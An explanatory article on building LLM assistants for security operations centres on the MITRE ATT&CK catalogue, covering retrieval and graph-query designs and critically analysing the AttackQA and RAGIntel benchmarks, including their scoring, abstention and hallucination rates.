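# MITRE ATT&amp;CK as a knowledge base for AI assistants in security operations

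## What ATT&CK is and how an assistant uses it

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit, started it in 2013 to support its research on catching intruders in Windows networks, and released it to the public in May 2015. Security teams now use its names and identifiers so that people in different companies can refer to the same behaviour by the same code. Anthropic, for example, used ATT&CK to classify what the holders of 832 banned accounts had done with its Claude models.

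Researchers and software companies have also begun to build ATT&CK into assistants, which are chatbots or agents that use a large language model to answer analysts' questions or draft their work. An analyst might ask one what a strange command on a server does, which known attackers have used it, and what to do next. ATT&CK has good material for some of these questions and very little for others.

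### The security operations centre

Most of the people asking work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and starts responding to intrusions. Some programs watch network traffic, others watch individual computers, and a central log system collects the records and raises an alert when they match a rule.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of work. A junior analyst first judges whether each alert is genuine, how severe it is and what it could affect. The analyst checks the alert against threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), the importance of the machine concerned and that machine's known weaknesses. The analyst closes the false alarms and passes the rest to a more experienced colleague, who investigates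 in depth. If someone has broken in, the team contains the damage, removes the attacker and restores the affected systems.

Most security alerts have no link to a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, had such a link. At that rate, even a very good filter passes on mostly false alarms. If a filter caught every real attack and wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless alerts, then for every 10,000 alerts an analyst would have to review one real attack and about a hundred false alarms. Under that load, some analysts suppress whole classes of alert or trust whatever severity score the tool assigns, which can let a careful attacker go unnoticed.

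Passwords stolen from one computer often work on others, so if an analyst needs an hour to recognise password theft, the attacker may already have reached several more machines. The analyst spends some of that hour looking things up, which is the part an assistant with a good reference source could most plausibly shorten.

### What the catalogue records

ATT&CK has three domains: enterprise (office networks and cloud services), mobile devices, and industrial control systems. Enterprise is by far the largest. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), in which MITRE staff set out the design, describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". If an attacker wants login details, the tactic is Credential Access. One technique is to copy them from the operating system, and sub-techniques cover the places they can be copied from.

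The counts in the table come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20, published on 13 October 2026. The examples all relate to one kind of theft, which the next part covers in detail.

| Kind of entry | What it records | Example | Number (enterprise, version 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | An attacker's goal at one stage of an intrusion | Credential Access | 15 |
| Technique | A way of reaching a tactic | T1003, OS Credential Dumping | 227 |
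| Sub-technique | A more specific variant of a technique | T1003.001, LSASS Memory | 479 |
| Group | A named set of attackers | G0007, APT28 | 178 |
| Software | Malware, or an ordinary tool that attackers use | S0002, Mimikatz | 842 |
| Campaign | A particular attack or series of attacks | C0025, 2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack | 57 |
| Mitigation | A kind of measure that can stop a technique from working | M1043, Credential Access Protection | 44 |
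| Detection strategy | A way of spotting a technique in logs | DET0363, for LSASS Memory | 703 |

Much of the catalogue's value comes from the links between these entries. For *AttackQA*, Krishna (2024) converted the catalogue into documents for a chatbot and counted 17,324 links in the version current at the time, compared with roughly 1,500 entries. Each link is a short typed statement. A group *uses* a technique or a piece of software, a mitigation *mitigates* a technique, a detection strategy *detects* one, and MITRE *attributes* a campaign to a group. A *revoked-by* link points from a retired entry to its replacement.

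Many links also carry a sentence or two of description, where MITRE keeps its most concrete material. A procedure, the exact way a particular attacker carried out a technique, has no entry of its own. MITRE's *Relationship Types* describes it as the text on the *uses* link between the attacker and the technique. An assistant loaded with only the entries therefore lacks the record of which attackers used which techniques, and how.

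### One entry and its links

When someone logs on to a Windows computer, the system keeps that person's credential material in the memory of a process called LSASS (Local Security Authority Subsystem Service). An attacker with administrator rights can copy that memory, extract the credentials, and use them to log on elsewhere. ATT&CK lists this as the sub-technique LSASS Memory, T1003.001, under MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020). It links to the parent technique T1003, MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), which also covers this kind of theft on Linux and macOS.

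In the October 2026 copy, the LSASS Memory entry links to 44 groups, 26 pieces of software and 9 campaigns. Each link has a description and a reference to the public report behind it. APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence, is listed as regularly using both public tools such as Mimikatz and its own password stealers. From there an analyst can follow a link to Mimikatz, a widely available program for extracting Windows credentials, and then to the other techniques it can carry out.

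The same entry lists seven mitigations. One is Credential Guard, a Windows protection for stored secrets. MITRE notes that it is off by default, has hardware requirements, and does not stop every form of credential theft. Others include tighter control of administrator accounts and unique passwords for local administrators.

The detection link leads to MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025), which describes an unusual process that opens LSASS with full access and then writes a memory dump, creates a file or changes the Windows registry. The page lists the log events that would show each step, along with five settings that each organisation has to fill in using knowledge of its own network. These include the legitimate programs that may access LSASS, such as antivirus software, which does so routinely, and the time allowed between the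 access and the dump. MITRE's example is five minutes.

### Where the entries come from

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE bases ATT&CK mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reporting, and updates it twice a year. It also adds techniques from published security research that resemble what attackers already do. In February 2026, MITRE set up an independent advisory council to support the programme's long-term upkeep (MITRE, 2026).

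ATT&CK therefore holds what someone has observed and published. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. The 44 groups listed under LSASS Memory are a minimum, and a technique with few examples may be rare, or victims may seldom write about it. An assistant that reports "no known group uses this" can only mean that ATT&CK lists no such group.

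The same authors advise against naming a culprit from techniques alone, because many groups share them. For example, MITRE lists 44 groups that have used LSASS Memory, so an analyst who knows only that the intruder copied LSASS memory can't tell which of them was responsible, or whether it was someone MITRE hasn't recorded.

### Three ways to get an answer

A language model can answer from memory, using what it learned in training. Since ATT&CK is public and widely written about, many of those answers will be right. But a model that finished training before October 2026 has no information about version 20. A model may also make up details that its training covered poorly, such as a well-formed identifier that belongs to a different technique or to none, and the analyst gets no document to check the answer against.

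Retrieval-augmented generation ("retrieval" for short) gives the model the relevant text along with the question. In the basic form that Krishna describes, it works like this:

1. A developer splits the catalogue into short documents, for instance one for each entry's description and one for each link. Krishna's average 75 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word.
2. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the model Krishna tuned. Passages close in meaning get similar lists. A database stores the results.
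3. When an analyst asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into numbers too.
4. The system compares the question with every document and fetches the k most similar ones. Krishna set k at 5 for the chatbot.
5. The language model receives those k documents and the question, with an instruction to answer from the documents. It can give the source of each answer, so the analyst can open the entry and check.

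A common measure for the fourth step is cosine similarity, which *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) defines for a question q and a document d as

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the two lists of numbers. The top of the fraction multiplies them position by position and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common.

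Every step after the fourth depends on what the search returned. If the right document is missing, the assistant should ideally abstain, meaning it says it does not have the answer. Otherwise, the model may answer from memory while the analyst assumes it is quoting ATT&CK.

Retrieval can also return incomplete lists. Suppose each link between a group and a technique is a separate document, and an analyst asks which groups copy LSASS memory. If the system retrieves five documents, the model sees at most five of the 44 groups and may present them as the full answer. Krishna avoided this by writing summary documents in advance, each with a complete list. Another option is to retrieve far more documents, which current models can easily read, but similarity scores alone do not show whether the set is complete.

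Because MITRE publishes the catalogue as structured data, an assistant can also query it as a database. The model's job is then to translate the analyst's question into a formal query, and the database finds the answer. *CypherBench* (2024) defines the task for graph databases, which store entries and the links between them: given the question and a description of the database's structure, produce a query in the language Cypher that runs and returns the right result. For the LSASS question, such a query might read:

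`MATCH (g:Group)-[:USES]->(t {id: "T1003.001"}) RETURN g.name`

This returns every group, in this case 44. *Construction and Natural Language Querying of a Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph* (2026) applies the approach to public data on software vulnerabilities and lists adding collections of attack patterns as future work.

Querying can go wrong when the assistant translates the analyst's question into a query. A query that follows the wrong link still runs, and the list it returns looks as authoritative as a correct one. The assistant must also decide whether to include indirect use. MITRE notes that one can count a group as an indirect user of every technique its software employs. Whether "groups that use LSASS Memory" should include a group that only has a tool capable of it depends on what the analyst meant, which can't be determined from the database.

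### Four kinds of question

Whether ATT&CK can supply an answer depends heavily on what the analyst asks.

An assistant can use ATT&CK to look up a fact, such as what Credential Guard protects or how APT28 stole passwords. A single entry or link between entries holds the answer, so the assistant needs no other source and only has to find the right passage and report it faithfully.

**Listing relationships.** An analyst might ask which campaigns involved LSASS Memory. Here too, ATT&CK contains the full answer, as far as it is publicly known. The difficulty is listing every campaign, and an analyst who sees five names cannot tell that four others are missing.

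An analyst has a log line, or a paragraph from a report, and wants to know which ATT&CK technique it shows. ATT&CK defines the techniques, but a person or a tool must still judge whether the evidence fits a definition. One action can fit several. In an example from Strom and colleagues, an attacker uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and read its memory. They count this as three behaviours: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. When the evidence is too vague to identify a sub-technique, Strom and colleagues map it only to the parent technique.

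A correct mapping also doesn't show that an attack is taking place. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a command that displays a Windows computer's network settings. ATT&CK lists it under System Network Configuration Discovery because attackers use it to learn about a network, but support staff also run it routinely to fix connections.

**Advising what to do now.** ATT&CK helps least when an analyst asks, "Someone has copied LSASS memory on this server. What should I do?" Its mitigations are meant to prevent a technique from succeeding, so advice to adopt Credential Guard comes too late. The entry does imply that anyone who logged on to the server may have had their credentials stolen, but the assistant needs the organisation's own logs to identify those people and to look for signs that the thief has used the credentials elsewhere. Only the organisation knows whether it can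 disconnect the server without stopping the payroll.

### How testers score the answers

Take a small invented trial. A SOC tests an assistant on ten factual questions, one written report about an attack, and three live incidents.

The testers first check the search step on the ten questions. For eight of them, the five documents the system fetched include the one with the answer, so context recall at k = 5 is 80%. This figure covers only the search. The model may still misread a document it received, or answer correctly from memory when the document was missing.

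The written report describes five ATT&CK techniques. The assistant names four, and three of those are right. Precision, the share of its outputs that are right, is 3/4, or 75%. Recall, the share of the right items that it found, is 3/5, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an assistant cannot get a high F1 by naming only one technique it is sure of or by naming every technique in the catalogue. F1 treats wrong and missing techniques as equally bad, but a SOC may not. A wrong technique can send an analyst after the wrong evidence, while a missing one can leave part of the attack unexamined.

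The testers time each of the three incidents from when an analyst opens it to when the analyst marks it resolved. The times are 20, 40 and 90 minutes, so the mean time to resolution is 50 minutes. This measure excludes the time an alert waits before anyone opens it, and one long case can change the average a great deal. The average also falls when an analyst accepts a wrong answer and closes a real intrusion after five minutes.

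## AttackQA, a chatbot built on ATT&CK

AttackQA is a set of 25,335 questions and answers about ATT&CK and a retrieval chatbot trained and tested on them. Badrinath Krishna, of the AI chip company SambaNova Systems, published it in November 2024. Krishna wanted to help SOC analysts stop attacks sooner by giving them fast and accurate answers.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so which did best matters little now. The work is still useful because Krishna built seven versions of the chatbot and scored each in two ways. Readers can use the difference between the scores to work out how often each version answered without finding the right document, which is when an assistant is most likely to mislead.

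### How Krishna made the questions

Krishna turned the catalogue into 17,760 documents. Each question comes from one document, which contains the answer. The pairs come from three sources:

- For 20%, people supplied both the question and the answer, using fixed rules.
- For 50%, people supplied the question and a language model wrote the answer.
- For the other 30%, the model wrote both.

The model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, which ran on SambaNova's chips at more than 1,100 tokens per second. At that speed, a developer can produce far more questions than a team of analysts could write. Each question-answer pair includes a short rationale for use in training.

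A typical question from the last group is "What is the purpose of KOPILUWAK?" The document on this malware is a single sentence describing a reconnaissance tool, written in JavaScript, that attackers have used since at least 2017 to profile victims and send instructions to infected machines (command and control). The reference answer includes the uses and the date but leaves out JavaScript, an omission that affects the scores below.

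When each link between a group and a technique has its own document, five retrieved documents can cover only five of the group's techniques. Krishna therefore wrote summary documents that each give a whole list, so retrieving one is enough to answer a question about that list.

These summaries are probably among the longest documents in the set. The longest document has 3,103 tokens, but only 104 of the 17,760 documents have more than 500. Krishna's embedding model takes at most 512 tokens, so it indexes only the opening of a longer list, though the answering model still receives the full text. This should work as long as each list begins by naming its subject.

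A summary only helps if the developer anticipated the list a user needs. For example, a document listing every technique one group uses isn't enough to answer "which groups use both LSASS Memory and PowerShell?", because the assistant has to combine two lists. A database query can combine them without a summary written in advance.

*MITRE-SAGE* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) tested the database approach with an assistant in which one model writes database queries while others search text and the web. The researchers wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about links between entries in ATT&CK and in related catalogues of software weaknesses and vulnerabilities. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The assistant answered 89.0% correctly. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 31.0% without retrieval. A model with ordinary retrieval scored 22.8%, even though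 it received 20 documents per question.

The test put ordinary retrieval at a disadvantage. Each document in that system covered one entry and its attributes, apparently with no summaries like Krishna's, so the documents may not have contained the lists. The test still supports Krishna's judgement that links need separate treatment.

### Filtering out bad pairs

A small model writing answers quickly makes mistakes, so Krishna used a larger model to reject bad pairs. Krishna tested this filter on 80 pairs already labelled as good or bad, of which 26 were bad.

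General-purpose models did this job badly. Llama 3 70B, a larger model from the same family, accepted every pair. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, caught only 2 of the 26 bad pairs. Krishna reports GPT-4o's precision, the share of accepted pairs that were good, as 79%. But it accepted 24 bad pairs and there were only 54 good ones, so its precision was at most 54/78, or 69%.

Krishna then fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, which means continuing a finished model's training on examples of one particular job. As training went on, the model rejected more pairs, so precision rose while recall, the share of good pairs it accepted, fell. Krishna chose the version after 65 training steps, with 84.2% precision and 89% recall, preferring to lose some good pairs in order to remove more bad ones. Those percentages match these counts:

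| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good pairs (54) | 48 | 6 |
| Bad pairs (26) | 9 | 17 |

Before filtering, 26 of the 80 pairs (32.5%) were bad. Of the 57 pairs the filter accepted, 9 (15.8%) were bad, so it roughly halved the share of bad pairs. The second figure is imprecise because there were so few pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 27%. It may also be too low, because Krishna chose when to stop training by looking at results on these same pairs.

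If the 80 pairs were typical of those the language model helped to write, and the fifth written entirely by people has no errors, then about one pair in eight in the finished benchmark is bad. That is some 3,200 of the 25,335 pairs, including about 320 of the 2,533 that Krishna held back for testing.

When a reference answer contains an error of this kind, a chatbot that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that answers correctly. A model trained on thousands of question-answer pairs from the same source is more likely to make that mistake than one that wasn't.

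*AttackSeqBench* (2025), a question set about the order in which attackers carry out their steps, was also generated from ATT&CK material, and its developers discarded 35.82% of the questions as below standard. Three security experts then answered and rated a random sample of 35 questions from each sub-task. This sample is also small, but someone who tries to answer a question may notice that it is ambiguous or has two right answers, which a filter that only accepts or rejects finished question-answer pairs can easily miss.

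### Finding the right document

For the search step, Krishna fine-tuned E5 Large V2, an open embedding model from Microsoft, on the AttackQA training questions. The table gives context recall on the 2,533 test questions for three values of k, the number of documents fetched.

| Embedding model | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 Large V2, as released | 57.6% | 69.84% | 72.8% |
| OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large | 65.1% | 80.85% | 83.58% |
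| E5 Large V2, fine-tuned | 81.48% | 92.18% | 93.29% |

The tuned model put the right document first more often than OpenAI's model put it anywhere in the top five. Fetching ten documents instead of five raised the rate of finding the right one by at most three percentage points for each of the three models. When the right document was not in the top five, it was usually not in the top ten either.

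Krishna attributes the failures to specialist vocabulary. An embedding model positions text by its meaning, but it can't do this for a made-up name such as KOPILUWAK unless the name appeared in its training data.

Krishna gave the model that experience by fine-tuning it. Each training question came with the document that contained the answer and several that did not. Training moved the numbers for the question closer to those for the right document and further from the others, a method called contrastive learning. Krishna picked the wrong documents at random but left out close relatives of the right one, because they might also contain the answer. For example, T1562.002 was never used as a wrong document for a question about T1562.001.

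This precaution probably has a drawback, because analysts often need to tell apart two sub-techniques of the same technique, and this training gave the model little practice at it.

Ordinary keyword search might have solved part of the problem with less effort, since the word KOPILUWAK appears in the KOPILUWAK document. Krishna compared only embedding models and left more complex designs out of scope. The MITRE-SAGE assistant uses keyword ranking when a question contains a known identifier, and combines it with embeddings when the question only describes something.

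### Seven versions of the chatbot

Krishna tested seven of the nine possible pairings of the three embedding models with three answering models: Llama 3 8B as released, Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on AttackQA, and GPT-4o.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it a mark between 0 and 1. Krishna told it to take marks off for contradicting the reference, leaving out relevant details, and adding irrelevant ones. The scores are averages of these marks, so a score of 86 doesn't mean that 86% of the answers were right.

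Krishna then calculated two averages. **Hard correctness** averages the marks unchanged, so an abstention earns nothing. **Soft correctness** does the same, except that when the search missed the right document, the set sentence saying that the chatbot did not have the answer counts as fully correct.

| Embedding model | Answering model | Hard | Soft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 72.38 | 81.58 | 9.20 |
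| E5, as released | Llama 3 8B, as released | 60.97 | 75.10 | 14.13 |
| E5, as released | Llama 3 8B, tuned | 70.24 | 78.49 | 8.25 |
| E5, as released | GPT-4o | 63.99 | 82.27 | 18.28 |
| E5, tuned | Llama 3 8B, as released | 76.03 | 78.60 | 2.57 |
| E5, tuned | Llama 3 8B, tuned | 86.07 | 88.12 | 2.05 |
| E5, tuned | GPT-4o | 79.08 | 82.87 | 3.79 |

On the hard score, replacing the released E5 embedding model with the tuned one added 15 to 16 points, whichever model wrote the answers. Tuning the answering model added 9 to 10 points. The version with both tuned models scored 86.07, and the version with only OpenAI's models scored 72.38. About half of that difference came from better search, since GPT-4o scored 79.08 with the tuned E5.

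Krishna says tuning the answering model helped because, having trained on questions about a document, the model could answer new ones from memory even when the search failed to find it. This can explain only part of the gain. With the tuned embedding model, the search missed the document for 7.82% of questions, so answering from memory could have added at most 7.82 points, but tuning the answering model added 10.04.

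One can estimate how much each source contributed. Let r be context recall, a the average mark when the document is present, and m the average mark when it is missing. Then

hard score = r × a + (1 − r) × m

Each answering model has a score with the released E5 and another with the tuned one. If a and m stay the same when the search changes, that gives two equations for two unknowns:

| Answering model | Average mark with the document (a) | Average mark without it (m) |
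|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 81 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 92 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 17 |

The assumption is rough, since questions that a good search fails on are probably harder in other ways too. For GPT-4o with OpenAI's embedding model, a result not used in the calculation, the formula predicts a score of 71.4, and the actual score was 72.38.

By this estimate, most of the benefit of tuning came from higher scores when the model had the document in its context. Some of that improvement is real, but the published examples show that some of it is a matter of style.

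On the KOPILUWAK question, the released Llama had the right document and answered that KOPILUWAK is a JavaScript-based reconnaissance tool, used since at least 2017 for victim profiling and command and control. The document supports every part of this answer, but the judge gave it 0.8 because the reference answer does not mention JavaScript. The tuned Llama gave a shorter answer that matched the reference exactly and got 1.0.

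Another test question is about the purpose of the "Office Test" registry key, a Windows setting. According to the ATT&CK entry, attackers can use this key to run their own code every time someone opens Word or Excel, and Microsoft "is thought" to use it for testing and debugging. The reference answer gives only testing and debugging, and states it as fact. The tuned Llama repeated the reference answer word for word and scored 1.0. GPT-4o answered that the key lets a user name a file to run whenever an Office application starts, and scored 0.4. The released Llama answered that attackers may abuse the key to keep their access to a machine, and scored 0.

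An analyst who found that key during an investigation would have learned more from the answer that scored 0. The reference answer does fit the literal question better, since the key's purpose is not to be abused by attackers. But the case shows that a high score can depend on copying the habits of the reference answers, including their errors. Krishna used the same family of models to write most of the answers, filter them and score the results, which could make this bias stronger.

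### Answering without the document

The soft and hard scores differ only when the search missed the document and the chatbot abstained. In the published examples, an abstention scored zero under hard scoring, so each point of difference represents one abstention per hundred questions. The table converts the differences into counts out of the 2,533 test questions.

| Embedding model | Answering model | Document missing | Abstained | Answered anyway |
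|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 485 | 233 | 252 |
| E5, as released | Llama 3 8B, as released | 764 | 358 | 406 |
| E5, as released | Llama 3 8B, tuned | 764 | 209 | 555 |
| E5, as released | GPT-4o | 764 | 463 | 301 |
| E5, tuned | Llama 3 8B, as released | 198 | 65 | 133 |
| E5, tuned | Llama 3 8B, tuned | 198 | 52 | 146 |
| E5, tuned | GPT-4o | 198 | 96 | 102 |

With the released E5, GPT-4o abstained on 61% of the questions whose document was missing. The released Llama abstained on 47% and the tuned Llama on 27%. Tuning made Llama more accurate but less likely to abstain when it should.

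Krishna had tried to prevent this by adding 3,323 training examples, about an eighth of the total, in which the document was missing and the correct reply was the fixed apology. But Krishna took those questions from the main training set, where they also appeared with the right document and a full answer. The model therefore learned both the facts and the apology for the same questions. It may have learned the facts better, though Krishna did not test this.

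For a question about KOPILUWAK, the released E5 and OpenAI's embedding model both failed to find the document. The released Llama and GPT-4o abstained. The tuned Llama fabricated an answer, stating without support in its sources that KOPILUWAK is a command-line utility that compresses and encrypts collected data before an attacker sends it out of the network. An analyst who believed this might search for stolen files leaving the network, when the tool is for studying a victim and controlling the infected machine.

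The two abstentions and the false answer all received 0 under hard scoring. Soft scoring would give the abstentions full marks and still give the false answer 0.

Answering from memory sometimes worked. Asked when attackers were first seen using MoleNet, another piece of malware, the tuned Llama replied 2019 without having the document. The judge gave this 0.8 rather than full marks because the ATT&CK entry gives "at least 2019". GPT-4o and the released Llama abstained and scored zero. An analyst reading the tuned model's replies about KOPILUWAK and MoleNet would see two short, confident statements and could not tell from the wording which one was false.

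The estimates above suggest how often such answers were right. With the released E5, the tuned Llama averaged about 21 out of 100 on the 764 questions with missing documents. It scored zero on the 209 where it abstained, so it averaged about 29 on the 555 it answered. GPT-4o answered only 301 and averaged about 43 on those. GPT-4o seems to have been better at choosing which questions to attempt, though these averages rest on the same rough assumption as the estimates.

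With the released E5, the tuned Llama leads GPT-4o on the hard score, 70.24 to 63.99, but GPT-4o leads on the soft score, 82.27 to 78.49. With the tuned E5, which misses few documents, the tuned Llama leads on both scores.

Neither score alone is a good basis for choosing an assistant. Hard scoring treats an abstention and a false answer as equally bad, so guessing can only raise the score. Soft scoring gives a justified abstention the same credit as a correct answer, so a chatbot whose search never found anything and that always abstained would score 100. Separate counts of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers would let each SOC decide how heavily to weigh wrong answers.

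Even with both models tuned, the chatbot answered 146 questions, about 6% of the test, without the right document. An analyst can guard against this by opening the source that the chatbot links to. The link was correct for 88.91% of questions, compared with 92.10% for GPT-4o using the same search, although GPT-4o had a lower correctness score.

### Limits of the test

Because the questions came from the documents, they tend to share the documents' vocabulary. Someone asking about KOPILUWAK already knows the malware's name, but during an incident an analyst may have only a strange file or a log line and has to work out what to ask. AttackQA tests whether a chatbot can look up facts and read prepared lists, but not whether it can match a log line to a technique or advise on what to do next.

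Each question also has exactly one right document, so the benchmark has few of the harder questions that require an assistant to combine facts from several places. One task in the MITRE-SAGE tests was to profile attacker groups and malware, which depends on several linked facts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.156 out of 1 for correctness on this task, and the assistant with database queries scored 0.511.

Krishna included every document in the training data and held back only some of the questions, reasoning that a chatbot's documents are also known in advance in daily use. That is true only until MITRE publishes a new version. The 92.18% context recall was measured on documents used in training, and the search may do worse on malware that MITRE adds later, whose names the embedding model was not trained on. A SOC could fine-tune the models again after each release, at some cost. Habibzadeh and colleagues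 argue that fine-tuned models are often impractical in security work, partly for this reason.

SambaNova also had a commercial interest in the result. Krishna generated the data on its hardware, fine-tuned the models on its SambaStudio platform and ran the judge on its cloud service. The paper's main claim is that open models tuned this way can beat OpenAI's. The published scores support that for this benchmark, but Krishna fine-tuned Llama on 22,802 AttackQA pairs and compared it with a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained on any of them.

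Krishna included no analysts in the evaluation and measured no response times, so the idea that such a chatbot would help a SOC stop attacks faster is untested. A correct answer in two seconds saves little time if the analyst spends ten minutes confirming it, or if looking things up was only a small part of the work.

### Later use

No one appears to have published a re-test of AttackQA with models from 2025 or 2026. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, the page for Krishna's paper lists one dataset and no models that cite it. The 2025 survey of language models in SOCs by Habibzadeh and colleagues repeats the finding that the tuned open models beat GPT-4o, without rerunning the test.

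The same three researchers built a new benchmark of 3,000 questions for MITRE-SAGE, and two of them checked every question-answer pair by hand. *MiST* (2026), a project that trains language models for security work, uses other tests, including CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both cover threat intelligence, and SecEval, which has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions on security.

Krishna's figures are for GPT-4o and may not hold for its successors. Re-testing with a current general-purpose model would show whether it still needs a tuned search to find names like KOPILUWAK, and how often it declines to answer when the search fails.

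## RAGIntel and the value of retrieval

*LLM-powered threat intelligence* (Alhuzali, 2025, *PeerJ Computer Science*) presents RAGIntel, a research assistant that searches ATT&CK before it answers questions about cyberattacks. RAGIntel's questions describe an attack and ask which techniques the attackers used or who they were, whereas most of AttackQA's questions ask for a fact about something they name.

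Alhuzali tested four language models on 339 such questions, with and without the search, and describes the results as comparable in the abstract. If that is right, a SOC might question the need for a search system, since ATT&CK is public and models learn much of it in training.

### How RAGIntel searches

1. RAGIntel loads ATT&CK's web pages and cuts the text into chunks of 2,000 characters, then cuts each chunk into pieces of 500. Neighbouring pieces overlap a little, so that a cut does less damage to the meaning.
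2. For each question, RAGIntel runs two searches, a combination known as hybrid search. One uses an embedding model, as AttackQA does. The other, BM25, looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, so a name like KOPILUWAK counts for far more than "malware". RAGIntel merges the results, removes duplicates and keeps ten pieces.
3. A second model, the reranker, puts the ten in a new order. An embedding model processes the question and the pieces separately. A reranker reads the question together with each piece, which takes longer but can pick up more detail.
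4. RAGIntel passes only the top three pieces to the language model. Alhuzali calls this compression, though it shortens the list and not the text.

Alhuzali kept only three short passages because earlier research had found that models often overlook material in the middle of a long context. But an attack report can describe more than three techniques, and three passages are unlikely to cover them all.

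### The questions and CTIBench

Of the 339 questions, 110 come from CTIBench, which Alam and colleagues published in 2024. It has five tasks. One consists of 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Two more, with 1,000 questions each, ask for the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability and for the vulnerability's severity. Alhuzali used the other two:

- In technique extraction (60 questions), the model reads a description of an attack and lists the identifiers of the ATT&CK techniques in it.
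- In attribution (50 questions), the model reads a threat report with the names blanked out and says which group or malware was responsible.

The remaining 229 questions come from a data set on Hugging Face. Each is a short attack description with a technique identifier as the answer. The data set's creator does not explain how they collected or checked the questions.

CTIBench's own prompts for technique extraction include the full list of technique identifiers, so the model can choose from the list and doesn't have to remember that T1003 is OS Credential Dumping. That leaves retrieval little to add beyond the longer descriptions. Alhuzali removed the list because the knowledge base already held the identifiers and the aim was to test the search. This is a better test of retrieval, but it makes RAGIntel's scores not comparable with other published CTIBench scores.

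### RAGIntel's scores

Alhuzali used Ragas, a software library in which a language model scores the answers. All the scores run from 0 to 1:

- Factual correctness is an F1 score. Ragas splits the answer and the reference answer into separate statements and counts the matches.
- Response relevancy is how well the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true.
- Noise sensitivity is how often the model makes wrong statements despite having relevant passages, so lower is better.
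- Faithfulness is the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved passages support.

The last column has the F1 score of the same model without RAGIntel.

| Questions | Model | Factual correctness | Response relevancy | Noise sensitivity | Faithfulness | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique extraction | GPT-3.5 | 0.150 | 0.669 | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.474 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.153 | 0.843 | 0.078 | 0.145 | 0.217 |
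| | BART | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.224 | 0.345 | 0.144 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.005 | 0.595 | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.119 |
| Attribution | GPT-3.5 | 0.037 | 0.791 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.057 | 0.826 | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.208 |
| | BART | 0.000 | 0.413 | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.049 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.094 | 0.441 | 0.000 | 0.283 | 0.140 |
| Short descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 0.115 | 0.713 | 0.029 | 0.118 | 0.339 |
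| | GPT-4o mini | 0.186 | 0.684 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.226 |
| | BART | 0.023 | 0.481 | 0.035 | 0.169 | 0.095 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.061 |

Two other scores measure only the search. Context precision, which rewards a search for ranking relevant passages first, was 0.790 for technique extraction, 0.091 for attribution and 0.340 for the short descriptions. Context recall, which Ragas defines as the share of the reference answer that the passages cover, was 0.465, 0.344 and 0.418, in the same order. Krishna used a different measure for AttackQA.

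### Was the performance comparable?

In all twelve rows, the model scored higher alone than with RAGIntel. GPT-3.5 alone scored about three times as high on technique extraction. These figures don't support calling the results "comparable", but they don't prove that retrieval hurt performance, because the two columns may measure different things.

The reference answers for technique questions are bare lists of identifiers, so Ragas counts any explanation as a wrong statement. In the invented trial described earlier, an assistant names three of the five correct techniques and one wrong one, for an F1 of 0.67. If it also writes two sentences explaining each technique, Ragas counts twelve statements and three matches. Precision drops to 25% and F1 to 0.35, although the list of techniques is the same. Alhuzali read the answers, judged them generally good, and attributes the low scores partly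 to this mismatch. Alhuzali does not say how the F1 scores for the models alone were calculated, or whether those models had the list of identifiers.

Aliases caused another problem. One attribution question describes an Iranian group that attacked Israeli organisations through Microsoft's cloud services, and the reference answer is OilRig. Both OpenAI models answered APT34, another name for OilRig, and GPT-4o mini gave both names, but each model scored 0 for factual correctness.

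The search had also returned poor passages for that question. All three were fragments of the reference lists on ATT&CK's web pages, with the titles of articles about OilRig and other groups but no description of what OilRig does. BART, an older and much smaller model, copied the fragments into its answer and got the highest faithfulness score, 0.776.

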